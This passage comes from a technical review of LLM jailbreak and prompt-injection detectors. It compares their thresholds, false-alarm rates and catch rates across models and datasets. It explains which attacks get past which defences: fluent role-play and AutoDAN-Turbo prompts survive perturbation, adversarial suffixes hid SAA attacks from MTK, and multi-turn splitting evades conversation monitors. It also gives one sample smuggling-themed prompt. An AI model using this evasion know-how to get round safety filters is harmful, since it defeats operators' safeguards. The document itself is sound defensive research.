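The later paper describes no such filter. It labels prompts as malicious based on the data set they came from, so a harmful request that Qwen always refuses still counts as an attack. Some of these prompts may also contain no jailbreak for an edit to disrupt. The request about facial features reads like a plain question, with no suffix or role-play.

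Zhang and colleagues' results therefore measure how often JailGuard catches prompts that would otherwise succeed, while the later results measure how often it catches prompts from harmful data sets, whether or not they work. An operator who wants to prevent harmful answers needs the catch rate for successful attacks. One who wants to find users making harmful requests also needs to know about failed attempts.

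This difference matters more if the later test omitted JailGuard's rule of flagging any prompt whose copies are all refused. In describing the detection rule, the later paper mentions only the divergence test, although its code may also include the refusal rule. The researchers acknowledge that consistent refusals may have led them to underestimate JailGuard, and that their configuration may be "suboptimal".

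If they did omit the refusal rule, that could explain part of the ranking failure on Qwen. Qwen mostly refused the attacks with adversarial images, which made up 200 of the 900 harmful prompts. Suppose it refused every copy of all 200 and they scored below every benign prompt. The rule would then move them to the top of the ranking and raise the AUROC from 0.44 to about 0.66. Even if Qwen consistently refused every missed attack, the AUROC could rise only to about 0.80.

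The refusal rule can't reduce false alarms, because it only adds flags. Filtering out unsuccessful attacks wouldn't reduce them either, since that leaves the benign prompts unchanged. So the false-positive rates of 35.3% on LLaVA and 51.9% on Qwen are stronger evidence against the default settings than the catch rates are.

These false-alarm rates are also well above what the original study would predict. Zhang and colleagues' published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 21% for images, compared with 13.83% for text. At those rates, the later test's mix of images and text would produce about 17% false alarms. InternVL3's rate was fairly close to that, while LLaVA's was about twice as high and Qwen's three times as high. The benign prompts differed from the original ones, which may explain some of the increase but not the differences between models.

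JailGuard was also at a disadvantage because the researchers tuned their own detectors' thresholds on validation data but kept JailGuard's defaults. Zhang and colleagues call JailGuard's settings model-specific and recommend adjusting them, including the mixture of alterations, before deployment. A new threshold alone wouldn't improve the AUROC on Qwen, but a different mixture might, such as one without rotation. The test set was also difficult. Even with tuned thresholds, the researchers' detectors flagged between 10% and 25% of the same benign prompts on average, depending on the model and the layer used.

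### Stronger, weaker and newer models

Zhang and colleagues also tried generating the responses with a stronger model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5. On 100 attacks from their data, this improved detection by 2% to 13%, depending on the alteration. They still recommend using the protected model's own responses, partly because GPT-4o cost more than twice as much.

This trial is weak evidence that the threshold transfers. It included no benign prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues don't state which threshold they used. They also chose attacks that had succeeded against GPT-3.5. If GPT-4o refused every copy of some attacks, the refusal rule would have flagged those attacks regardless of the threshold.

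They expect a much weaker model to cause more false alarms, because a model such as GPT-2 could give unpredictable answers to complicated prompts and react more strongly to small edits, but they report no measurements of this. They also exclude models without safety training, because an attacker can get harmful answers from those models without a jailbreak.

Reusing an old threshold is not necessarily safer on a newer model. JailGuard had its worst results on Qwen2.5-VL, which is newer than MiniGPT-4. In Lin and colleagues' tests, described earlier, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate by about 91% on Vicuna but by only 38% on the newer Qwen2.5. This may be because safety training had already stopped the most fragile attacks, so a larger share of those that still worked could also survive random edits.

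Reasoning models may shift the scores again because they write out intermediate steps before answering. If a detector compares those steps too, differences in reasoning could raise the score even when the final answers agree. If it compares only the final answers, long reasoning would mainly add to the compute needed for each copy. This is an inference from how the detectors work, and an operator would have to measure the effect on their own model.

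### A threshold that did transfer

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) reports a threshold that transferred between vision-language models with little loss. The detector looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by poisoning a model's training data. A backdoored model might say "dog" whenever an image contains a certain mark. HalluProbe judges whole models rather than users' prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreak detectors.

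It asks the model to describe 100 ordinary images, each in two ways. One procedure adds noise to the image and exaggerates the model's tendency to mention things that aren't there. The other suppresses that tendency. HalluProbe collects the words that appear only in the exaggerated descriptions and calculates

score = share of the most common word − share of the second most common word.

If "dog" made up 6% of the collected words and the next most common word 2%, the score would be 0.04. A clean model's invented words should be more varied, so its score should be closer to zero.

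Guo and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.023 using versions of LLaVA-NeXT with one type of backdoor. They then tested three models with six types of backdoor at that same threshold, using 24 backdoored and 24 clean versions for each combination. The table averages the published results over the six types, and its false-alarm figures are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Backdoored versions caught | Clean versions flagged | Accuracy |
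|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (used for calibration) | 91.7% | 1 of 24 | 93.8% |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.1% | 2 of 24 | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96.5% | 2 of 24 | 94.1% |

The samples are too small to give a precise false-positive rate, since two errors in 24 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%. But accuracy on the two new models is close to accuracy on the calibration model.

Several features of the task may make it easier to transfer a threshold between models. HalluProbe pools words from 100 images, so one odd description has little effect, whereas one odd answer can decide JailGuard's verdict. The defender also chooses the images and uses the same ones for every model. Decoding always picks the highest-scoring word, which removes the variation from sampling temperature. The score is a difference between two shares of the model's own words, so it doesn't depend directly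 on how often the model refuses or how it phrases a refusal.

Results for ToT, another detector in the same experiment, suggest that the task matters more than HalluProbe's particular score. ToT perturbs text prompts and looks for answers that change unusually little. Guo and colleagues also calibrated its threshold on LLaVA-NeXT, where its average accuracy was 82%, compared with 81% on InternVL2.5 and 83% on Qwen3-VL. They judged each model by the share of many inputs that ToT flagged. A threshold on a perturbation-based score can therefore transfer between models when the detector combines results from many controlled inputs, but a jailbreak detector has to judge each user's prompt separately.

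HalluProbe's accuracy also stayed high over a range of thresholds around 0.023, and Guo and colleagues found a similar range on all three of their models. Such a range on only one model would be weak evidence that a threshold transfers to others. On GPT-3.5, most of JailGuard's text alterations kept accuracy at around 80% for thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1, but its defaults still performed badly on Qwen.

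## Does a threshold hold when the users' prompts change?

When Zhang and colleagues compared JailGuard with other detectors, one of the others caught 99.43% of attacks but let only 5.77% of benign prompts through. Its threshold was based only on harmful requests. Thresholds based on benign prompts can also fail if the chatbot's users write differently from the people who wrote those prompts. In one set of tests, thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign prompts flagged up to 30% of real users' prompts. Most of this evidence comes from detectors that don't perturb the prompt, so only part of it applies to those that do.

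### A threshold set without benign prompts

The detector that blocked almost everyone was a perplexity filter, which doesn't perturb the prompt. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so the gibberish in a GCG suffix scores higher than ordinary sentences. The filter checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests.

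This rule comes from Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. It sets the threshold at the highest score of any AdvBench request, so that none of those requests triggers the filter without text added by an attacker. But it doesn't limit how many benign prompts are flagged. If benign prompts had the same spread of scores as the 520 AdvBench requests, only about one in 521 would exceed the threshold, a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The rate in Zhang and colleagues' test was 94.23%, almost 500 times higher. The filter caught 99.43% of attacks, but flagging 94.23% of all prompts at random would have caught 94.23% of them.

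The same rule had a much lower false-alarm rate in its original setting. Jain and colleagues ran the windowed filter on AlpacaEval instructions, and it flagged 8.87% of them on average. The rate ranged from 2.48% to 16.15%, depending on which of five models calculated the perplexity. They considered even one false alarm in ten "untenable" and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

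The gap between the two studies could be due to the benign prompts or the model that calculates perplexity. Prompt length may also matter, because a longer prompt has more windows and a single unusual window is enough to trigger the filter. If each window of ordinary text has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt with two windows triggers the filter 2% of the time, and a prompt with 50 windows triggers it 39% of the time. AdvBench requests are mostly single sentences, so a threshold based on them makes little allowance for users who paste in long documents.

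*SafeAligner* (2024) also set the threshold for its perplexity baseline at the highest GPT-2 perplexity of any AdvBench prompt. Reusing this rule makes comparisons between papers look consistent, but it doesn't control false alarms in any of them. A safer approach, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is to choose the perplexity threshold that gives a set false-positive rate on benign emails. The paper also warns that a single threshold may not suit prompts on different topics.

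### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when a threshold does come from benign prompts, but from the wrong ones. They used a windowed perplexity filter and four detectors that read a model's internal signals, none of which perturbs the prompt:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representations with those of 1,600 reference prompts.
- GradSafe is the gradient-based detector described earlier.
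- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal representations of MTK's reference prompts.

They ran each detector on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve attack families. They set the thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, allowing a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Then they measured the false-positive rate on 500 prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts from real chatbot users.

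MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. GradSafe ranged from 7.8% to 30.4%, the linear probe from 12.4% to 19.8%, and the perplexity filter from 12.2% to 17.4%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of benign prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

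Sampling error can't explain most of these results. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the true rate to about 9%, and most combinations were above that. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its false-positive rate stayed below the rate from the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak markers made little difference.

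For MTK and the linear probe, thresholds set on Dolly were too low for real users partly because both detectors were built using Dolly prompts. MTK's benign reference prompts include 300 from Dolly, and the linear probe was trained on the same reference prompts. The calibration prompts were different but came from the same source, so both detectors gave them unusually low scores, which lowered the 95th percentile used as the threshold. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat likewise worked better on ToxicChat.

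### What recalibration costs

An operator can bring false alarms back to the budget by calibrating on real users' prompts. This raises the threshold in most cases, so the detector catches fewer attacks. The next table shows the effect for four of the detectors on Vicuna, with catch rates averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector | ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Catch rate, Dolly threshold | Catch rate, ToxicChat threshold |
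|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 26.0% | 74.4% | 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 9.8% | 77.2% | 52.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.4% | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Recalibration did not make the detectors worse. Their earlier catch rates had depended on flagging two to five times as many real users as the false-alarm limit allowed.

MTK's average catch rate after recalibration was between 55% and 74%, depending on the model, but it caught some attacks far less often. On Llama 2, it caught only 11.4% of SAA attacks, which combine a fixed template with an adversarial suffix, even though its AUROC for that family was 0.942.

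These two figures are compatible because the SAA scores were bunched together. If every attack in a family outscores exactly 94% of benign prompts, the family's AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that allows 5% false positives still misses every attack, because it lies above the scores of 95% of benign prompts. Something close to this happened on Llama 2. The catch rate for SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, an increase of 11 false alarms among the 500 benign test prompts.

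Tehabsim and colleagues note that the Llama 2 result is sensitive to which prompts are in the calibration set, so with another sample the detector could have caught far more or fewer of these attacks. The low catch rate on Llama 3, 0.2% with an AUROC of 0.918, was more stable. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of AutoDAN prompts and 12.4% of prompts from DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into smaller parts. Its AUROC was above 0.92 for both AutoDAN and DrAttack.

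The original SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, so the researchers built another 850 with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. When the researchers removed only the suffix, MTK caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffix therefore hid these attacks from MTK, although nobody had designed it to do that.

These are threshold failures, because most attacks outscored most benign prompts. Others were ranking failures, which recalibrating the threshold can't fix. For example, HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 was 0.09, which means the benign prompt outscored the attack in about 91% of pairs.

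A stricter limit on false alarms widened the gap between AUROC and catch rate. The following results are averages over the twelve families on Llama 3, with thresholds set on ToxicChat.

| Detector | AUROC | Catch rate, 5% budget | Catch rate, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
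| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

At a 1% false-positive budget, the linear probe caught an average of 41.6% of attacks, the highest of any internal detector on any model. MTK had the best AUROC in the table but caught less than half as many attacks as the probe at that budget. Perplexity filtering was poor overall, but at the same budget it caught every SAA prompt on Llama 3, while MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and the probe caught none. An operator worried about suffix attacks could use perplexity filtering alongside another detector, as long as the combined false-positive rate stays within the budget.

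The researchers caution against using these figures to rank the detectors, because they adapted GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models themselves. The catch rates also count attack prompts whether or not they would have produced anything dangerous. In a manual check of 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### Adding examples of one attack

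An operator who finds a gap like MTK's on SAA might add examples of the missed attack to the detector's reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that this often worked for that attack but reduced the catch rate for others.

The effect depends on how MTK uses its reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it ranks them by closeness to the new prompt and calculates the average rank of the *k* nearest benign ones:

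*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) Σ *m*ⱼ, summed over *j* = 1 to *k*.

Here *m*ⱼ is the number of malicious reference prompts that are closer than the *j*-th nearest benign one. If the order is benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious, benign, then the three benign prompts rank first, third and sixth, and *r* is 3.33. An isolation forest algorithm then measures how unusual the pattern of ranks across the layers is. Changing the reference prompts therefore changes every new prompt's score.

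The malicious half of the reference set has 800 prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of them with prompts built like SAA attacks and recalibrated the threshold to a 5% budget. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts from the original source. Each cell below gives the catch rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families. The figures are averages over three reference sets, so they differ from those above.

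| Reference prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-like replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the change eliminated the gap but lowered detection of the other attack families by about six or seven points. On Llama 2, detection of the other families was no lower than in the control, so most of the decline probably came from losing the original prompts rather than from the SAA examples. On Mistral, the change slightly reduced detection of SAA, which it was meant to improve, and nearly eliminated detection of everything else.

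Even a random change of reference prompts can matter this much. When the researchers drew new reference sets but kept the same test prompts, MTK's catch rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also repeated the published evaluation with 50 random seeds, which changed both the attack sample and the reference set. The published seed had the highest average AUROC of all the runs on three models and the second highest on the fourth. The researchers don't say why they chose those seeds, but an operator who built a new reference set should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

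### The same failure in other detectors

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found a larger shift when they extended GradSafe to whole conversations. They used GradSafe to score every run of three consecutive user messages, and took the highest of these as the conversation's score. They chose the threshold on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 183 benign ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated on subjects such as cooking and travel. That threshold flagged 8.74% of the generated conversations and 90.85% of 2,000 WildChat conversations.

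Some of this increase arises because the threshold was chosen to maximize F1, a measure that combines precision and catch rate, on a set in which three-quarters of the conversations were attacks. That favours a low threshold. The generated conversations were also short, mostly two user messages, while the WildChat sample matched the attacks in length. Longer conversations have more chances to produce one high score, as with windows in the perplexity filter. But recalibrating the threshold would not solve the whole problem, because the AUROC also fell from 0.98 to 0.76, which means that real conversations were harder to tell from attacks across thresholds.

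Sheta and colleagues also found and kept jailbreak templates and other adversarial-looking text in their WildChat sample. Anyone who calibrates on real traffic has to deal with such prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts assumed to be benign include ten unlabelled attacks, which have the ten highest scores. A 1% false-alarm budget allows ten prompts to score above the threshold, and the attacks take all ten places. The threshold is then the highest benign score, so the detector flags almost no legitimate prompts but misses every attack that scores lower. An operator with a tight budget should therefore read the highest-scoring calibration prompts before setting the threshold.

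*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three classifiers that look for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. These classifiers don't perturb their input either. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one data set, then used it unchanged on other data sets.

| Benign text | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
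|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the calibration source | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Benign prompts from a jailbreak data set | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The calibration source had 399 benign prompts. By the earlier sampling-error formula, a threshold with four of their scores above it should produce a true rate of false alarms between roughly 0.4% and 2.5%, so most of the increases are far too large to be due to chance. There is also no general correction factor that an operator could apply in advance. ProtectAI-v2's false-alarm rate was almost exactly on budget for the jailbreak data set's benign prompts, but about forty times the budget for emails and tables. The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 did much better on emails and tables than on the jailbreak data set.

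A frozen threshold can also be too high. Biswas asked the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B whether each input contained an injection, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. The test attacks were instructions hidden in documents, such as an order to reply in another language. The AUROC was 0.909, but at the frozen threshold the model missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of benign documents, when 1% was allowed. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.424 on the same kind of attack, which is worse than chance, so it needed a different score.

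Detectors that flag unfamiliar input are especially vulnerable to changes in users' prompts. *JailDAM* (2025) presents one for models that accept images. It learns what benign inputs look like, without training on harmful examples, and flags anything that differs. In its original evaluation, the benign test inputs came from the same data set as the training inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* added benign inputs from other sources, including questions about medical images. Precision fell from 0.949 to 0.569, while the catch rate fell only from 97.6% to 94.5%.

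JailDAM's AUROC also fell, from 0.913 to 0.706, so it had become worse at telling attacks from benign inputs. The drop in precision alone would not have shown this, because precision can fall simply when a test contains a smaller share of attacks. To fix the problem, the researchers trained a second model on harmful inputs and compared the two models' scores. On their main test set, this raised the catch rate from 70.6% to 93.4% but lowered the false-positive rate only from 27.1% to 24.4%.

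### What carries over to perturbation-based detectors

A threshold set from a false-positive budget is a quantile of benign scores, for perturbation-based detectors as for any other. If high scores are more common among another group's benign prompts, the same threshold will flag a larger share of them.

Suppose a detector like JailGuard flags 2% of factual questions and 32% of open-ended requests. If a tenth of the calibration prompts are open-ended, the overall false-positive rate is 5%. On a creative writing site where half of the prompts are open-ended, it is 17% with the same model and detector. Conversely, an operator who calibrated on the writing site's prompts and then moved to a service with mostly factual questions would have fewer false alarms than they had allowed for, but would miss attacks that a lower threshold could have caught.

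It is not known whether real users' prompts would score higher or lower than curated ones on a detector that counts refusals. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests they usually scored higher, partly because two of the detectors had similar curated prompts among their reference prompts. A detector that counts refusals has no reference prompts, so that explanation doesn't apply. Curated collections may even contain more open-ended tasks than some services receive.

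Prompt length could also shift the scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, JailGuard's random character edits affect each character with a probability of 0.5%. About 61% of the copies of a 100-character question would therefore be identical to the original, while a 2,000-character prompt would receive about ten edits per copy. A threshold set on short questions has hardly been tested on edited text. The effect on the scores depends on how much the extra edits change the model's responses, which an operator would have to measure.

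There is some direct evidence that false alarms depend heavily on the benign prompts. In the comparison with SPD described earlier, SmoothLLM with swaps and RA-LLM each flagged short factual questions more than three times as often as AlpacaEval instructions on Vicuna, with the same settings. Attacks can also cluster near a perturbation-based threshold. In Hu and colleagues' tests of Gradient Cuff on Vicuna, a slightly lower false-positive target halved the catch rate for AutoDAN.

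The reference-set results are harder to apply to perturbation-based detectors. The closest equivalent is a detector that uses example attacks to choose its alterations, as JailGuard and SemanticSmooth do. Adding more examples of one attack family might make such a detector favour the alterations that break that family, at the expense of others. This is a guess based on the design, and MTK's results give little indication of how large the effect would be.

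JailGuard's high false-positive rates on LLaVA and Qwen don't isolate the effect of new users, because both the model and the benign prompts differed from those used to set its threshold. A cleaner test would keep the model, alterations and number of copies fixed. The operator would set one threshold on curated prompts and another on real users' prompts, compare both on a separate sample of real traffic, and report results separately for each kind of prompt and each attack family. With 1,000 prompts from each source for calibration and 500 for testing, JailGuard would need 20,000 responses, which would cost about $25 at the one cent per prompt that Zhang and colleagues report.

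## Which attacks get past a threshold that stops others?

Attacks get past a perturbation-based detector when they still work after its edits. Random character changes usually break an optimized suffix such as GCG's, but they barely affect a long role-play scenario or the meaning of a persuasive request. The model then answers every edited copy of these prompts, as it would with a harmless question, so the detection score stays low. A threshold low enough to catch such an attack would also flag many ordinary prompts.

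Lin and colleagues tested several defences on Vicuna against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies in fluent prompts. The table shows how far each defence reduced each attack's success rate compared with no defence.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 91% | 47% | 35% |
| SemanticSmooth | 98% | 78% | 45% |
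| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 100% | 80% | 53% |
| Erase-and-check | 100% | 94% | 54% |

These five defences are almost equally good at stopping GCG attacks, but none of them stops much more than half of those from AutoDAN-Turbo. The perplexity filter, which doesn't perturb the prompt, stops none of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks.

The same defense can vary widely in how well it stops one family of attacks. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 only from 56% to 34%. The two groups may have used different settings or versions of the model, but the gap is large enough that relying on a single published figure for any family is risky.

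### What happens to the score when an attack survives

A detector's scoring rule determines how fragile an attack must be before the detector can catch it. Suppose one detector makes ten copies and flags a prompt if the model refuses at least half of them. Another makes eight copies and flags a prompt if even one response differs from the rest or if the model refuses every copy, roughly as JailGuard does. If each copy of an attack succeeds or fails independently, they catch it this often:

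| Share of copies in which the attack survives | Majority vote, ten copies | One odd response, eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 62% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 3% | 83% |
| 95% | under 0.01% | 34% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second rule catches much sturdier attacks but causes the false alarms described earlier. Neither rule catches an attack that succeeds on every copy. This is a ranking failure, because the attack scores as low as a question about bread recipes and no threshold can separate the two.

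SmoothLLM's guarantee doesn't cover role-play jailbreaks, because it assumes the attack relies on a suffix that stops working when a few characters change. A role-play jailbreak has no such suffix, and its scenario may still make sense after more changes than the defence makes. A perturbed copy of the prompt then has almost no chance of defeating the attack, so the majority vote gives the same result as the undefended model.

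### JailGuard's results by attack family

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on twelve kinds of text attack. For every kind, at least one type of alteration caught more than three-quarters of the attacks, but the best alteration depended on the kind of attack.

Translating prompts into another language and back caught 90.31% of attacks based on human-written templates and 88.84% of "Jailbroken" attacks, which exploit known weaknesses in safety training. Synonym replacement caught 96.84% of TAP attacks. Punctuation insertion did worst on long prompts, including the templates and GPTFuzz, which generates variations on such templates, because a few added punctuation marks don't change the meaning of a long prompt.

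Zhang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of synonym replacement. They explain their design by saying that synonym replacement is ineffective against template-based jailbreaks, with much lower accuracy than most other alterations, but when discussing their results they say that word-level and sentence-level alterations detect long jailbreaks well. The TAP figure doesn't resolve this, because TAP rewrites a request repeatedly instead of fitting it into a fixed template.

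At the same threshold, synonym replacement and translation also flagged far more benign prompts than punctuation insertion did, so part of their advantage comes from raising every prompt's score. To find out which alteration works best against each attack family, an operator would have to set a separate threshold for each alteration so that all of them have the same false-positive rate.

The same problem affects the comparison between JailGuard and SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM with character swaps caught 44.98% of all attacks. When Zhang and colleagues kept the swaps but scored the responses by JailGuard's method, the catch rate rose to 84.48%. The false-positive rate rose too, from about 6% to 36%, judging by their published precision figures. JailGuard's score may be better at separating attacks from harmless prompts, but this comparison can't show that because the two detectors had such different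 false-positive rates.

SmoothLLM's overall catch rate also reflects the choice of attacks. Half of the attack prompts tried to hijack the model for another task, such as making a spam filter answer "not spam". When a hijack fails, the model usually returns to its original task instead of refusing, so a detector that counts refusals finds few. If SmoothLLM caught none of the hijacks, its 44.98% overall would mean it caught about 90% of the jailbreaks.

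SmoothLLM's detection rate varied even among jailbreaks. With character insertions, it caught 90.32% of GPTFuzz attacks, 62.80% of Jailbroken attacks and 55.56% of "Parameters" attacks. "Parameters" attacks rely on changing the model's generation settings, so their wording may contain little for an edit to break.

Some attack families are too small to judge. DeepInception, which builds nested fictional scenes, contributed only two prompts, so every detector's catch rate for it was 0%, 50% or 100%. A detector that caught both could still have a true catch rate as low as 16%. The 55.56% for Parameters could come from five catches out of nine, although larger samples can produce the same figure.

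The hardest cases were requests near the limit of what the model will answer. In one TAP prompt, a supposed story writer asks how a character could carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. SmoothLLM, JailGuard and a defence that reminds the model to be safe all missed it. The model treats the request as harmless with or without edits, so its responses show no sign of an attack for the detector to pick up. People might disagree about whether a prompt like this counts as an attack, and a detector that caught it would probably block real novelists too.

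### Testing the assumptions directly

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a larger test of fluent attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and academic papers. These "semantic" attacks have no short passage whose removal would stop them from working. One is a long story about plane-crash survivors, each an expert in something, who must answer a village's questions to earn food and shelter.

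Pratap and colleagues identified the assumption behind each of six defences and predicted, before looking at the data, what would happen if semantic attacks violated it. They ran the defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. An automated judge decided whether each response complied with the harmful request, and three people checked a sample of its decisions.

Five of the defences were tested on the 100 single prompts. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the words in each of seven copies of a prompt, asks the model to fill them in, and takes a vote across the copies. The last three columns give attack success rates.

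| Defence | Assumption | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | Stated: a few character changes break the attack's suffix | 38% | 49% | 1.0% |
| Erase-and-check | Stated: the attack is a block of added text of limited length | 20% | 43% | 4.0% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Implicit: hiding and restoring words removes the attack | 36% | 28% | 0% |
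| SemanticSmooth | Implicit: rewriting breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | 32% | 62.5% | 0.4% |
| Perplexity filter | Stated: attacks are statistically unusual text | 11% | 52% | 1.6% |

Four of the models refused every attack without any defence, so a defence could only help on Phi-4 and Granite. Neither SmoothLLM nor SemanticSmooth clearly protected those two. This fits the predictions, because SmoothLLM's character changes leave a story understandable and a faithful rewrite by SemanticSmooth preserves the harmful request.

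Pratap and colleagues argue that defences can make a model less safe. Their main example is the rise from 24% to 38% for SmoothLLM on Phi-4 (*p* about 0.03). They suggest that typographical noise disrupts refusals in a model that is only just inclined to refuse. But the table contains 30 comparisons between a defence and no defence, and even if no defence had any effect, one or two would reach that level by chance.

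Other increases are harder to explain. Attack success rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. Both defences normally block a prompt or let it through unchanged, so neither should turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The defended and undefended runs may have differed in some other way, such as in how the models generated their responses. That possibility weakens the evidence that SmoothLLM raised attack success on Phi-4.

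Self-denoised smoothing's 28-point reduction on Granite was twice as large as that 14-point rise and very unlikely to be due to chance, so the audit is wrong to call the rise the largest effect in the single-prompt tests. The same method did not help Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues point out that a model asked to fill in missing words in a role-play prompt will tend to reconstruct the role-play, though hiding words evidently sometimes removes enough of it to matter.

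Erase-and-check gave the same average success rate, 13.16%, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In each of the 1,800 tests, the safety filter judged the shortened versions of a prompt either all safe or all unsafe. A role-play scenario is still recognizable as one after half of it is erased, so erasing text did not expose a plain request that the filter could recognize.

According to the audit, every version of the prompt was labelled unsafe in 283 tests of erase-and-check, yet the defence missed jailbreaks in 91 of those tests. Kumar and colleagues' rule flags a prompt if any version is judged harmful, so the defence should have caught all 91. The "unsafe" label may describe the model's responses instead of the filter's verdicts.

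The perplexity filter flagged nothing at any of five thresholds in 3,000 tests, which included 346 successful jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues report that the attacks' perplexity was at or below the range for benign text. If so, the filter failed to rank attacks above benign text, and no threshold could fix that. Without the perplexity data, the lack of flags could also mean that all five thresholds were too high.

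The audit tested the sixth defence, a conversation monitor that doesn't perturb prompts, on attacks that spread a harmful request over four messages. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15.1% of the others. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single prompts but complied in 75.7% of these conversations. A perturbation-based detector that examines one message at a time would probably perform poorly too, since each message looks harmless by itself, but the audit didn't test such a detector on these attacks.

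The audit gives no false-positive rate for benign users. Pratap and colleagues say they did not study refusals of ordinary prompts, and the "false positives" they report for the monitor are alarms in attack conversations where the model didn't comply. An operator might want those alarms. The audit therefore shows how often attacks succeeded, but not the operating point of any defence or how many more false alarms would come with catching more attacks.

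### Attacks designed for the defence

The attacks in the audit were public prompts, written without any particular defence in mind. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker knows which defence is in place. Several groups have tested perturbation-based defences with adaptive attacks, but the strength of those attacks varied widely.

Robey and colleagues report that adaptive GCG attacks on SmoothLLM were "no stronger" than ordinary ones. GCG can't be applied directly to SmoothLLM, so they optimized the attacks against a simplified stand-in and then tested them on the real defence. The attacks may have failed mainly because the stand-in was a poor match for SmoothLLM, rather than because SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks.

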